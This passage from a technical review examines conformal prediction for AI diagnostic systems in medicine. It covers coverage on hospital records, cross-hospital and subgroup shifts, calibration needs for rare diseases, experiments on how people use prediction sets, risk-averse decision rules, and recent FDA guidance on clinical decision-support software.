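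More labelled studies would make calibration more stable, but each report needed 24 labels from a radiologist. The 97 studies were those the radiologists completed in the time available, not a random sample. A better automatic check would reduce this labelling. Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared 14 measures with the radiologists' judgements. The best was GREEN, which counts clinically significant errors and had a rank correlation of 0.70. They have not yet tested it as the acceptance check in conformal prediction.

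## Studies on patient records, across hospitals and patient groups

In hospital records, unlike exam questions, each disease appears about as often as real patients have it. Records are also incomplete. One patient may have a full panel of blood tests and the next only a pulse and a temperature. A missing test is itself informative, because doctors tend to order tests when they suspect something. The reference diagnosis is also less certain than an exam answer, since it is often another doctor's judgement. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared prediction sets with the answers that several experts gave for the same case. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included unlikely ones too.

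These studies use records of past care in which doctors never saw a prediction set, so they can't show whether one would have helped. Much of the evidence also comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, whose records make up the public MIMIC collections.

### Next-word probabilities as disease probabilities

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's probabilities can serve as the probability that a patient has a disease. The study used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians who reviewed the charts had found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. Gao and colleagues converted each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to text and gave it to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B.

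For each disease, the researchers asked the model for a yes or a no and read the probability of each answer from the output layer. In a separate prompt, they asked for a percentage. They also trained XGBoost, a conventional classifier, to predict the disease from the model's internal representation of the text instead of using its answer. As a benchmark, they trained XGBoost directly on the original numbers.

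The output-layer and stated probabilities were no better than chance at telling patients with a disease from those without it, with average AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.509. The classifier that used the internal representation almost matched the benchmark for sepsis, so the models had encoded useful information about the patients that their probabilities didn't reflect. The comparison favours the classifiers, because they learned from this hospital's patients while the language models answered without any examples. Both language models are also old, and a current one might do much better.

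Gao and colleagues did not use conformal prediction, but their results show how it would work with probabilities that barely vary. The output-layer probability of disease was always between 0.323 and 0.337. If a clinic calibrated on these probabilities for heart failure, with a 90% target and one minus the probability as the score, every prediction set would include "no heart failure", which is correct for the 89% of patients who don't have it. To reach 90%, the sets would also have to include "heart failure" for about 9% of patients, more or less at random. The sets would then meet the 90% target overall but miss about nine in ten of the patients with heart failure.

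Better calibration in the older sense wouldn't necessarily help. Llama's stated probabilities for heart failure were off by 77 percentage points on average, but by only one point when the prompt included the patient's sex. A model can get an error that small by assigning every patient a risk of about 11%, which is correct on average but doesn't help identify who is ill.

### Predicting early death from intensive-care notes

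Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, applied conformal prediction to GPT-4o's predictions from real patient notes. The patients had acute kidney failure and had come to intensive care through the emergency department. GPT-4o read all the notes from their first 24 hours in intensive care and predicted whether they would die in hospital, which is a prognosis rather than a diagnosis.

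Of 4,714 admissions, 910 (19.3%) ended in death. The researchers dropped most of the survivors to get equal numbers of both outcomes, which left 1,354 records, half for calibration and half for testing. They asked GPT-4o the same question 30 times per patient and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens each time. They added up the probabilities of tokens containing "yes" or "no" and used one minus the probability of an outcome as its nonconformity score.

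Without conformal prediction, GPT-4o was right 53% of the time. It recognised 93% of the deaths but only 13% of the survivals. The prompt may partly explain the missed survivals, because it called for a yes if the note suggested that the patient was "at risk of in-hospital death", which is true of many intensive-care patients who survive.

With a 90% target, coverage was 90.4%, and 67.1% of the sets contained both outcomes. The published percentages also give the results for each outcome:

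| Prediction set | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| Only the right outcome | 45.5% | 1.2% |
| Only the wrong outcome | 0.3% | 18.9% |

The system gave a prediction set containing only survival for about four of the roughly 340 survivors in the test. Of all single-outcome sets, 29% were wrong, close to the 30% maximum possible under the theorem when a third of the sets contain one outcome.

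The results would be worse on an ordinary ward, where the two outcomes aren't equally common. If 19.3% of patients die and the rates in the table stay the same, coverage falls to about 85%, and nearly two in three of the sets containing only "death" would be wrong. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each outcome. This would restore coverage for survivors, but even more sets would contain both outcomes.

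### Thousands of possible codes

A yes-or-no question allows only a few different prediction sets, but Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, had 3,644 possible answers, the codes for causes of death in Portugal. They trained small Llama models on most of 843,103 death certificates from 2014 to 2021. The best version generated ten candidate codes per certificate, each with a probability. This isn't diagnosis either, since a doctor has already described the cause of death and the model only has to find the right code.

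The model's first choice was right for 80.6% of the certificates. At a 90% target, the large majority of prediction sets contained a single code, and only the certificates that were difficult for the model had larger sets. Having many possible codes therefore doesn't necessarily lead to large sets.

However, the common causes of death dominate these averages. When every code counts equally, the model found on average only 21% of the certificates belonging to a code. Its accuracy was 91% for tumours, 44% for external causes such as accidents and 53% for people who died before the age of 25. These figures are for the model's first choice, and the prediction sets may do better. But the 391 people under 25 made up less than 0.5% of the test certificates, so the sets could have left out the correct code for all of them and lowered overall coverage by less than 0.5 percentage points.

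The model also became less accurate with time. Its accuracy fell to 74.7% on certificates from the last six months of 2021, which were not in the training data. Another 71 certificates from those months had codes missing from the earlier data, and the model got one of them right. A threshold based on the earlier years would probably have been too strict for these months, because the model was now making more errors than the threshold would have allowed for.

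### Moving a model to another hospital

Each of the language model studies above used records from a single source. Most evidence on moving between hospitals comes from conventional classifiers that use measurements, or from networks that read images. The coverage theorem applies to all of these models in the same way, so a change of patients can break the guarantee for a language model too, but the size of the drop in coverage can't be inferred from these other models. A language model may cope better with a missing blood test, but it also depends on how a hospital writes its notes. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues found that text copied forward from earlier notes made survivors seem more ill than they were, and hospitals differ in such habits.

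Tuwani and Beam (2023) compared US intensive-care units whose patients differed so much that a classifier could usually identify which of two hospitals a patient came from, with an average AUROC of 0.94. Their task closest to diagnosis was to predict which of eight conditions a patient had. Reweighting the calibration cases fixed coverage in most transfers between hospitals, but on this task it increased the average prediction set from 4.9 to 6.8 conditions, and the set often contained all eight.

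Reweighting to correct for a change in patients doesn't always bring coverage up to its target. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) sorted pancreatic tumours into two subtypes using a model developed on other patient collections. Even with the correction, coverage was about 85% against a 95% target.

The largest drop in coverage comes from a deliberately extreme test. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease in 400 patients from a hospital in India, then tested them on 97 patients in Boston. The disease was much rarer in the Boston group. Seven of the 24 inputs were also missing there, so he filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%.

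The prediction sets mostly gave no warning of errors. One classifier returned a single diagnosis for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. That is exactly the share who had the disease, so labelling every patient as ill would have been equally accurate. Another classifier returned an empty set for more than half the patients, which would at least have alerted a doctor. Large sets show that a model can't distinguish between possible answers, but a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a patient is unlike any in its training data.

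Using data from many hospitals from the start helps maintain average coverage. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted death in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 US hospitals. They used different hospitals for training, calibration and testing, and the XGBoost version still had 89.5% coverage overall.

However, the sets contained "death" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the threshold could meet its target while missing most of the deaths. The GPT-4o sets instead missed survivors, because that model predicted death for nearly everyone. When You et al. calibrated separately by predicted risk and outcome, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%, but 63.7% of the sets then contained both outcomes.

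Coverage of deaths also depends heavily on the scale of the probabilities. You et al. multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, which left the ranking of patients unchanged. Coverage of deaths rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by four instead, it fell to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6% in both cases, so a hospital that monitored only this figure would have missed the change. A language model's probabilities can shift in a similar way when someone rewrites the prompt, as Llama's did in the heart-failure test.

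You et al. mainly wanted to deal with missing data. They picked a measurement that some hospitals record much more often than others, and set one threshold for patients who had it and another for those who didn't. With logistic regression, the separate thresholds reduced the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points, measured across all the test hospitals pooled together. Within individual hospitals, the average improvement was less than half a point, because pooling had let coverage that was too high at one hospital offset coverage that was too low at another. A buyer can therefore learn little about any one hospital from a vendor's figure for "82 hospitals".

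Calibrating on local cases fixed the problem in the studies that tried it. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) predicted deaths from sepsis using gene activity. Coverage for several of its models fell well short of the target on new groups of patients, but returned to about 90% after calibration on those patients' outcomes. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, restored coverage for a tumour detector at two new clinics with 1,000 local images. But these images were small squares cut from microscope slides, and the whole collection had only 50 slides from five clinics, so the study doesn't show that 1,000 images from a handful of patients would be enough for a hospital.

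### Coverage by patient group

Coverage can also fall short for some patients even when a model has not been moved to a new hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues tested an image classifier on seven skin conditions and met the overall coverage target. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles but below it for every other condition, including melanoma, the one a doctor would least want to miss.

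In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) studied skin-lesion classification by age, sex and ethnicity. They combined Google's Derm Foundation, an image model, with a small classifier and set an 80% target. In a collection of images from mostly white patients, the right diagnosis was among the top two in the prediction set for 80% to 100% of images of each condition, for both sexes and in all three age bands. In a collection from Asian patients, the range was about 70% to 90%.

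This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because the study reports set sizes and top-two accuracy for the groups but not coverage. It also compares ethnic groups only through two separate collections, which have different lists of diseases and kinds of photograph, so the gap may have nothing to do with ethnicity.

Studies of other conventional models did measure coverage by group, and some found large gaps. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (2026) predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Overall coverage was 89.8% in one test and 93.3% in another, against a 90% target. For the smallest groups of Black patients, coverage was 20 to 30 percentage points below the target, although the predicted doses were about as accurate as for other patients. Equal accuracy across groups therefore doesn't show that a model's uncertainty estimates are equally reliable.

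Tuwani and Beam found that such gaps widen when a model is used at a different hospital. When they predicted deaths at a new hospital, ordinary prediction sets reached the target coverage for only one of six ethnic groups, while reweighted sets reached it for five.

Separate thresholds for each group are the obvious remedy, but they run out of cases. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, compared several methods on MIMIC records, with patients grouped by race, gender and insurance. The tasks had at most three possible answers:

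| Method | Overall coverage | Average distance of groups from 90% | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90.8% | 27.1 points | 1.23 |
| Thresholds for one attribute at a time | 94.5% | 8.0 points | 1.26 |
| Thresholds for every combination | 96.5% | 19.7 points | 2.80 |
| Groups learned from the data | 90.1% | 0.8 points | 1.11 |

These distances weight small and large groups equally, and coverage with one threshold varied by more than ten points between runs, so the 27-point gap is only a rough figure. Splitting patients by every combination of attributes left too few cases per group and produced sets that contained nearly every answer. Zhong and colleagues' own method, in the last row, lets patients with similar patterns of error share calibration data. It did far better here, but it guarantees only average coverage, so a hospital would still have to check coverage in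 each group.

Coverage can be uneven even with separate calibration. *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction* (2026) used Mondrian conformal prediction to predict complications of diabetes from genetic data, with a target miss rate of 5%. A model trained on white British people missed 6.2% of heart-attack outcomes among South Asian patients and 9.9% among patients of African ancestry.

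### What a hospital would have to do

A hospital that wants a guarantee for its own patients must first collect past local cases similar to those the agent will see. It would then give the agent only what was in each record at the point when the agent would be used, and compare its answers with diagnoses confirmed later. It is easy to include later information by mistake. The models in the study by You and colleagues used data from the whole first day of intensive care, so their results don't apply to a decision at admission.

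The hospital then needs further labelled cases to check coverage for each important disease and patient group, and to measure how often singletons are wrong. A few dozen cases per group give only a rough estimate. Even with 100 test cases and true coverage of 90%, the measured figure will usually be between 84% and 96%. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with that many labelled cases should use them to improve the model instead.

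If the system also writes a report, the check has to include the text. *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues) uses a conventional network to choose heart diagnoses from an electrocardiogram, and conformal risk control to limit the share of diagnoses it misses. A language model only turns the list into prose. A program rejects the text if it mentions a diagnosis outside the list, but the rules don't require every listed diagnosis to appear. The language model could leave one out, and the limit on missed findings would no longer apply to what the doctor reads.

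Recalibrating after a model update mostly takes computing time, because the diagnoses of the stored cases remain valid. The method of Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues requires 30 questions for each of about 677 calibration patients, or roughly 20,000 queries. The hospital also needs the vendor to announce updates, and it has to keep adding recent cases, as the drop in accuracy on the Portuguese certificates shows.

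Rare diseases are the hardest part. The number of patients a hospital has to search to find enough confirmed cases for a disease's own threshold depends on how rare the disease is among people with the same complaint:

| Purpose | Confirmed cases | Patients searched, disease in 1 of 100 | Patients searched, disease in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that can exclude the disease, 90% target | 9 | 900 | 9,000 |
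| The same, 95% target | 19 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| Coverage that varies by about 3 points, 90% target | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, plus 100 cases to test it | 200 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

These are averages, and some hospitals will need to search more patients. To have a 95% chance of finding nine cases of the rarer disease, a hospital would have to search about 14,400 patients. A threshold set from nine cases is also unreliable, because there is a 13% chance that it will cover fewer than 80% of future patients with the disease.

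A hospital that sees 5,000 people a year with the complaint would find about five cases of the rarer disease. The hospital would need almost two years to collect nine cases and 20 years to collect 100, by which time doctors might be using different tests or a different definition of the disease. Sharing cases with other hospitals is faster, but the guarantee then applies to the hospitals' combined patients and may not hold at each hospital.

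Searching old records for the diagnosis avoids labelling everyone else, but it finds only the cases that doctors recognised. Patients with unusual symptoms, whose disease nobody identified, will be missing from the calibration set. The threshold will then be too strict for these patients, who most need the agent's help.

Even national data can include too few cases of rare conditions. One tenth of the Portuguese death certificates (84,303) included only 12 from the chapter on conditions that arise around birth, so at most one code in that chapter could have reached nine cases. Coutinho and colleagues also tried keeping the 1,999 most common codes and merging the rest into "Others". A hospital could do the same with rare diseases and set one threshold for the whole category. A doctor would then see from the prediction set that a rare disease was possible, but not which one, and coverage could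 still be poor for any single disease in the category.

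## How clinicians use prediction sets and what regulators ask for

Even after a hospital has calibrated an agent on its own patients, the doctor gets a list of diagnoses and still has to choose a test or treatment. A list that contains the right diagnosis doesn't help if the doctor picks the wrong one. Two large experiments from 2024 measured how well people use prediction sets, though the participants were members of the public, not clinicians.

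### Experiments with members of the public

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each person did one of three tasks: identifying an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or choosing the category of a name in a Wikipedia sentence. A third got no help, a third got the model's top three answers, and a third got conformal sets of varying size. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, so the conformal sets could help only by being shorter on average or by indicating through their size how certain the model was.

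| Task | Possible answers | Average conformal set | Effect compared with top three | Effect compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photos | 20 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions in comments | 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names in sentences | 20 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The effects are differences in average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation between participants. All six are statistically significant. On the comments, for example, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with the top three answers. The conformal sets did not consistently save time.

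On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than the participants who had the sets. Participants couldn't copy that answer because the sets didn't show which one the model ranked first. They also tended to do worse with the sets than without them on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries. The medical equivalent would be a rare disease that the doctor knows better than the agent does.

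Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn how far to trust the prediction sets. In practice, though, a doctor may wait weeks for a final diagnosis or never hear it.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found more mixed results. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. Twelve of the 16 images had blur, frost or another distortion that the calibration images lacked. Accuracy on these was:

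| Distorted images | Average set size | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 17 | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, smaller sets | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, larger sets | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Conformal sets did best on hard images with sets of about 30 labels, where the model's top answer was always wrong. When the sets averaged 91 labels, participants did no better than those shown no predictions. On easy images, the sets did worse than the other two displays, possibly in part because only those displays included the model's probabilities. Across all images, accuracy was 66% with conformal sets, 64% with the top ten answers and 63% with the top answer, so the choice of display made little difference on average.

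The result for hard images may also overstate how much prediction sets help. The sets in the experiment contained the right label for 90% of the hard distorted images. Across the full collections of distorted images, coverage ranged from 72% to 91%, depending on the distortion. A set that often omits the right answer would probably help much less.

Zhang and colleagues describe two other experiments. Babbar and colleagues found that people reported more trust in prediction sets than in a single answer, but there were only 15 participants per group, too few to detect a difference in accuracy. Straitouri and Rodriguez found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any label. A hospital could hardly require this of doctors, because they would have to give a wrong diagnosis whenever the set omitted the right one.

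### Evidence from clinicians

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* cites interviews by Lu and colleagues (2022) in which clinicians described two ways they would use prediction sets: to rule out a condition that would make a planned treatment dangerous, and to identify patients who should stay in hospital because a critical condition was still possible. Both uses depend on coverage for a particular disease, which average coverage doesn't guarantee.

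*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) comes closer to testing what happens when an agent passes uncertain cases to a human. It compared clinicians working alone, with AI predictions, and with an AI that withheld its prediction when uncertain. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with its predictions, and 62% with selective prediction. Withholding uncertain predictions therefore prevented nearly all of the drop in accuracy in these cases.

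However, the study found that selective prediction led clinicians to miss more diagnoses (false negatives). When the AI was wrong, clinicians using selective prediction missed 46% of the diagnoses that were present. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A conformal system that escalates a case could reduce this risk by giving the doctor the list of remaining diagnoses, but the experiment didn't test that.

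Doctors may also give too much weight to the system's suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, participants moved their answers towards the AI's prediction whether or not the system was accurate. They relied on the AI more under time pressure. Participants with more professional experience relied on it less, which protected them from bad advice but may also have led them to ignore good advice.

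Seeing an AI's uncertainty may make doctors trust it more rather than make them more cautious. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they also saw the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose more among junior doctors. These changes are an improvement only if the outlines were accurate enough to justify the extra trust, which can't be determined from trust ratings or review times.

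### How a prediction set can mislead

The most common mistake, which even researchers make, is to read the coverage rate as a probability for an individual patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that if a 95% prediction set contains diseases B and D, the patient has one of the two with 95% probability. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' study saw a similar statement, that there was a 92% probability that the answer was one of those listed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the method as giving an uncertainty bound for each individual. Scientists have long misread 95% confidence intervals in the same way.

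The chest-pain patient from the first section shows how far apart the two numbers can be:

| Coverage target | Prediction set | Agent's total probability for the set |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Reflux | 55% |
| 90% | Reflux, acute coronary syndrome | 82% |
| 95% | Reflux, acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism | 94% |

At the 80% target, a doctor who misread the coverage rate would think reflux was 80% likely, when the agent gave it a probability of only 55%, which may also be wrong.

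A doctor may also know things the agent doesn't. Suppose a patient mentions having taken a long flight the day before, which makes a clot in the lung more likely, and nobody enters this in the record. The clinic calculated its 90% from records alone, so the figure doesn't describe patients whose doctors have learned something this relevant that isn't in the record.

A set with only one diagnosis can lead to a different error because it looks like a firm answer. As shown earlier, 15% of these singletons can be wrong even when overall coverage is exactly 90%. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, conformal sets improved accuracy most when they contained only one answer, which suggests that people readily follow singletons and could be especially likely to accept a wrong one.

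People may not read long prediction sets carefully. When Zhang and colleagues' participants mislabelled an undistorted image, their prediction set contained the right label about 60% of the time. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* also warns that unlikely diagnoses in a set can misinform a clinician.

Probably the most dangerous misreading of a prediction set is that a disease missing from it has been ruled out. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* distinguishes people who form their own judgement and then check it against the set from people who look at the set first and consider only what is in it. An agent that gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 12% will still leave it out of the 90% set if the cut-off is 22%. A doctor who already suspected embolism might then drop the idea, and one who started from the set might never think of it.

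A correct label for this patient's set would need to read something like this, with invented figures:

> Possible diagnoses: reflux, acute coronary syndrome. In a test on 500 patients with chest pain at this hospital, lists like this one included the confirmed diagnosis for 90% of patients, and for 84% of those with acute coronary syndrome. Lists with a single diagnosis were wrong 12% of the time. These figures are averages, not probabilities for this patient. The list doesn't account for information missing from the record. A disease that isn't listed may still be the cause.

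The label should also give the number of calibration cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on a calibration set that is too small, since the basic guarantee holds for a set of any size.

When a set contains conflicting answers, the label could add advice on what to do. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung-cancer treatment, interprets such a set as a sign that the measurements are inconclusive. It recommends closer monitoring or further tests for these patients rather than a change of treatment.

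### Choosing for the worst case in the set

A doctor who reads the set correctly still needs a way to act on it. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, make the strongest theoretical case for prediction sets as a basis for decisions. They consider a cautious decision maker who wants a good result with high probability, not the best result on average. Each combination of an action and a true diagnosis has a utility, a number that expresses how good the outcome is. The decision maker chooses an action a(X) for a patient with description X, together with a minimum utility ν(X), so that

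P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to make the promised minimum as high as possible on average. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the decision maker knows nothing about the diagnosis except the prediction set, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome across the diagnoses in the set is least bad.

For the chest-pain patient, whose 90% set contains one dangerous disease, the utilities might look like this on an invented scale from 0 to 100:

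| Action | If it is reflux | If it is acute coronary syndrome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home with an antacid | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Do a heart tracing and blood tests first | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Admit and treat as a heart attack | 60 | 95 | 60 |

Applying the rule leads to the tests, which most doctors would also choose. The set contains the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average, and whenever it does, the utility is at least 90.

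Kiyani and colleagues prove that this cautious decision maker loses nothing by reducing everything known about a patient to a set, if the set is the right one. One such set consists of all diagnoses for which the best possible action achieves at least its guaranteed minimum. By the condition above, this set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. Applying the worst-case rule to it then gives at least the same minimum.

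This result applies to sets built around the utilities, not to ordinary conformal sets. The ideal set contains the diagnoses for which one action is good enough, which may not be the most probable diagnoses. Kiyani and colleagues' method, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates such sets from a model's probabilities and calibrates them to keep the usual coverage guarantee.

Researchers tested Risk-Averse Calibration on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four actions. A policy that maximised average utility chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to below 10% at an error level of 0.02, while average utility fell by less than 5%. The model was an image network, and the researchers used AI to help construct the utilities, so the size of the benefit would probably differ in a real clinic.

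The main objection is that a set without probabilities doesn't show which of its members are more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that, for this reason, there is no single best way to use a set for someone who wants the best average outcome. Suppose that reflux and acute coronary syndrome are the only possibilities. With the utilities above, sending the patient home is better on average if the chance of acute coronary syndrome is below about 2%, and testing is better if it is higher. The worst-case rule recommends testing whenever acute coronary syndrome is in the set, regardless of how likely it is.

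This matters most when the cut-off is low. In the debates between agents described earlier, one cut-off kept any answer with a probability of at least 0.8%. With a cut-off that low, nearly every patient with chest pain would have a dangerous disease on the list, and following the rule would mean testing nearly all of them. A set also doesn't show how severe each disease is, but this is less of a problem because doctors know which diseases are dangerous.

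The worst-case rule can also be too relaxed, because it doesn't account for diagnoses outside the set. At the 80% target, the set contains only reflux, so under the rule the patient goes home despite a 27% probability of acute coronary syndrome. At the 90% target, the rule leads to heart tests, which can't reliably detect the pulmonary embolism that the set leaves out. Showing the probabilities next to the set, as the prototype in the lung-cancer study does, would help with both problems if the probabilities are accurate.

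A prediction set can contain melanoma while the system still recommends routine follow-up. This counts as successful coverage even though it is a serious failure for the patient. Li and Yu (2026) therefore measure harmful actions directly in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*. Their method penalises such actions when it builds the sets, then uses separate cases to check how often patients with a severe disease receive a harmful recommendation.

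On chest X-rays, the penalty reduced these errors from 4.7% to 0.5% of severe cases. The average loss, which also counts unnecessary caution, tripled from 0.39 to 1.18, but always taking the safest action would have raised it to 2.94.

Li and Yu's checks also show how much evidence a safety claim needs. On skin images, their system made no harmful recommendation for any of 42 patients with squamous-cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. Because the method tests many policies and patient groups at once, it needs strong evidence for each claim, and 42 cases could establish only that the error rate was below 21.6%. At the same strictness, establishing a rate below 5% would take about 200 error-free cases, and a rate below 1% would take about 1,000. The method did not certify the 5% claim for this cancer, though it did for severe skin cancers as a whole. All these results come from stored images,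 so no doctor had to decide whether to follow a recommendation.

### US rules on diagnostic software

In the United States, the rules for a diagnostic agent depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from this category. The Food and Drug Administration explains its current interpretation of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that replaced a 2022 version on January 6, 2026.

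The exclusion would not cover many of the systems described in earlier sections. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that it doesn't apply to software that analyses medical images or signals, so an agent that reads X-rays or electrocardiograms remains a device. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is also generally a device, according to CITI Program, a research-training organisation. This would probably include an agent that interviews patients and tells them what conditions they might have.

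An agent that reads written records and advises a doctor could qualify if it meets several conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the one most relevant to prediction sets. The software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient.

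A prediction set alone probably wouldn't meet this condition. A doctor reviewing the basis for this patient's list needs to know which findings put acute coronary syndrome on it, while a coverage rate only describes how often such lists have contained the correct diagnosis. The condition also doesn't require an error rate, so a vendor could meet it without measuring coverage. A system that acts on a singleton without involving a clinician would be even less likely to qualify for the exclusion, since nobody would review the recommendation.

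Under the new guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement of its device requirements for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A wrong singleton is no less dangerous under reduced enforcement, and hospitals are left to do more of the checking.

The FDA presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI. But the agency issued the guidance without asking for public comment, and the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). It therefore contains no AI-specific rule on how a diagnostic agent should report its uncertainty. On January 7, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation"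 on the Menu* (2026).
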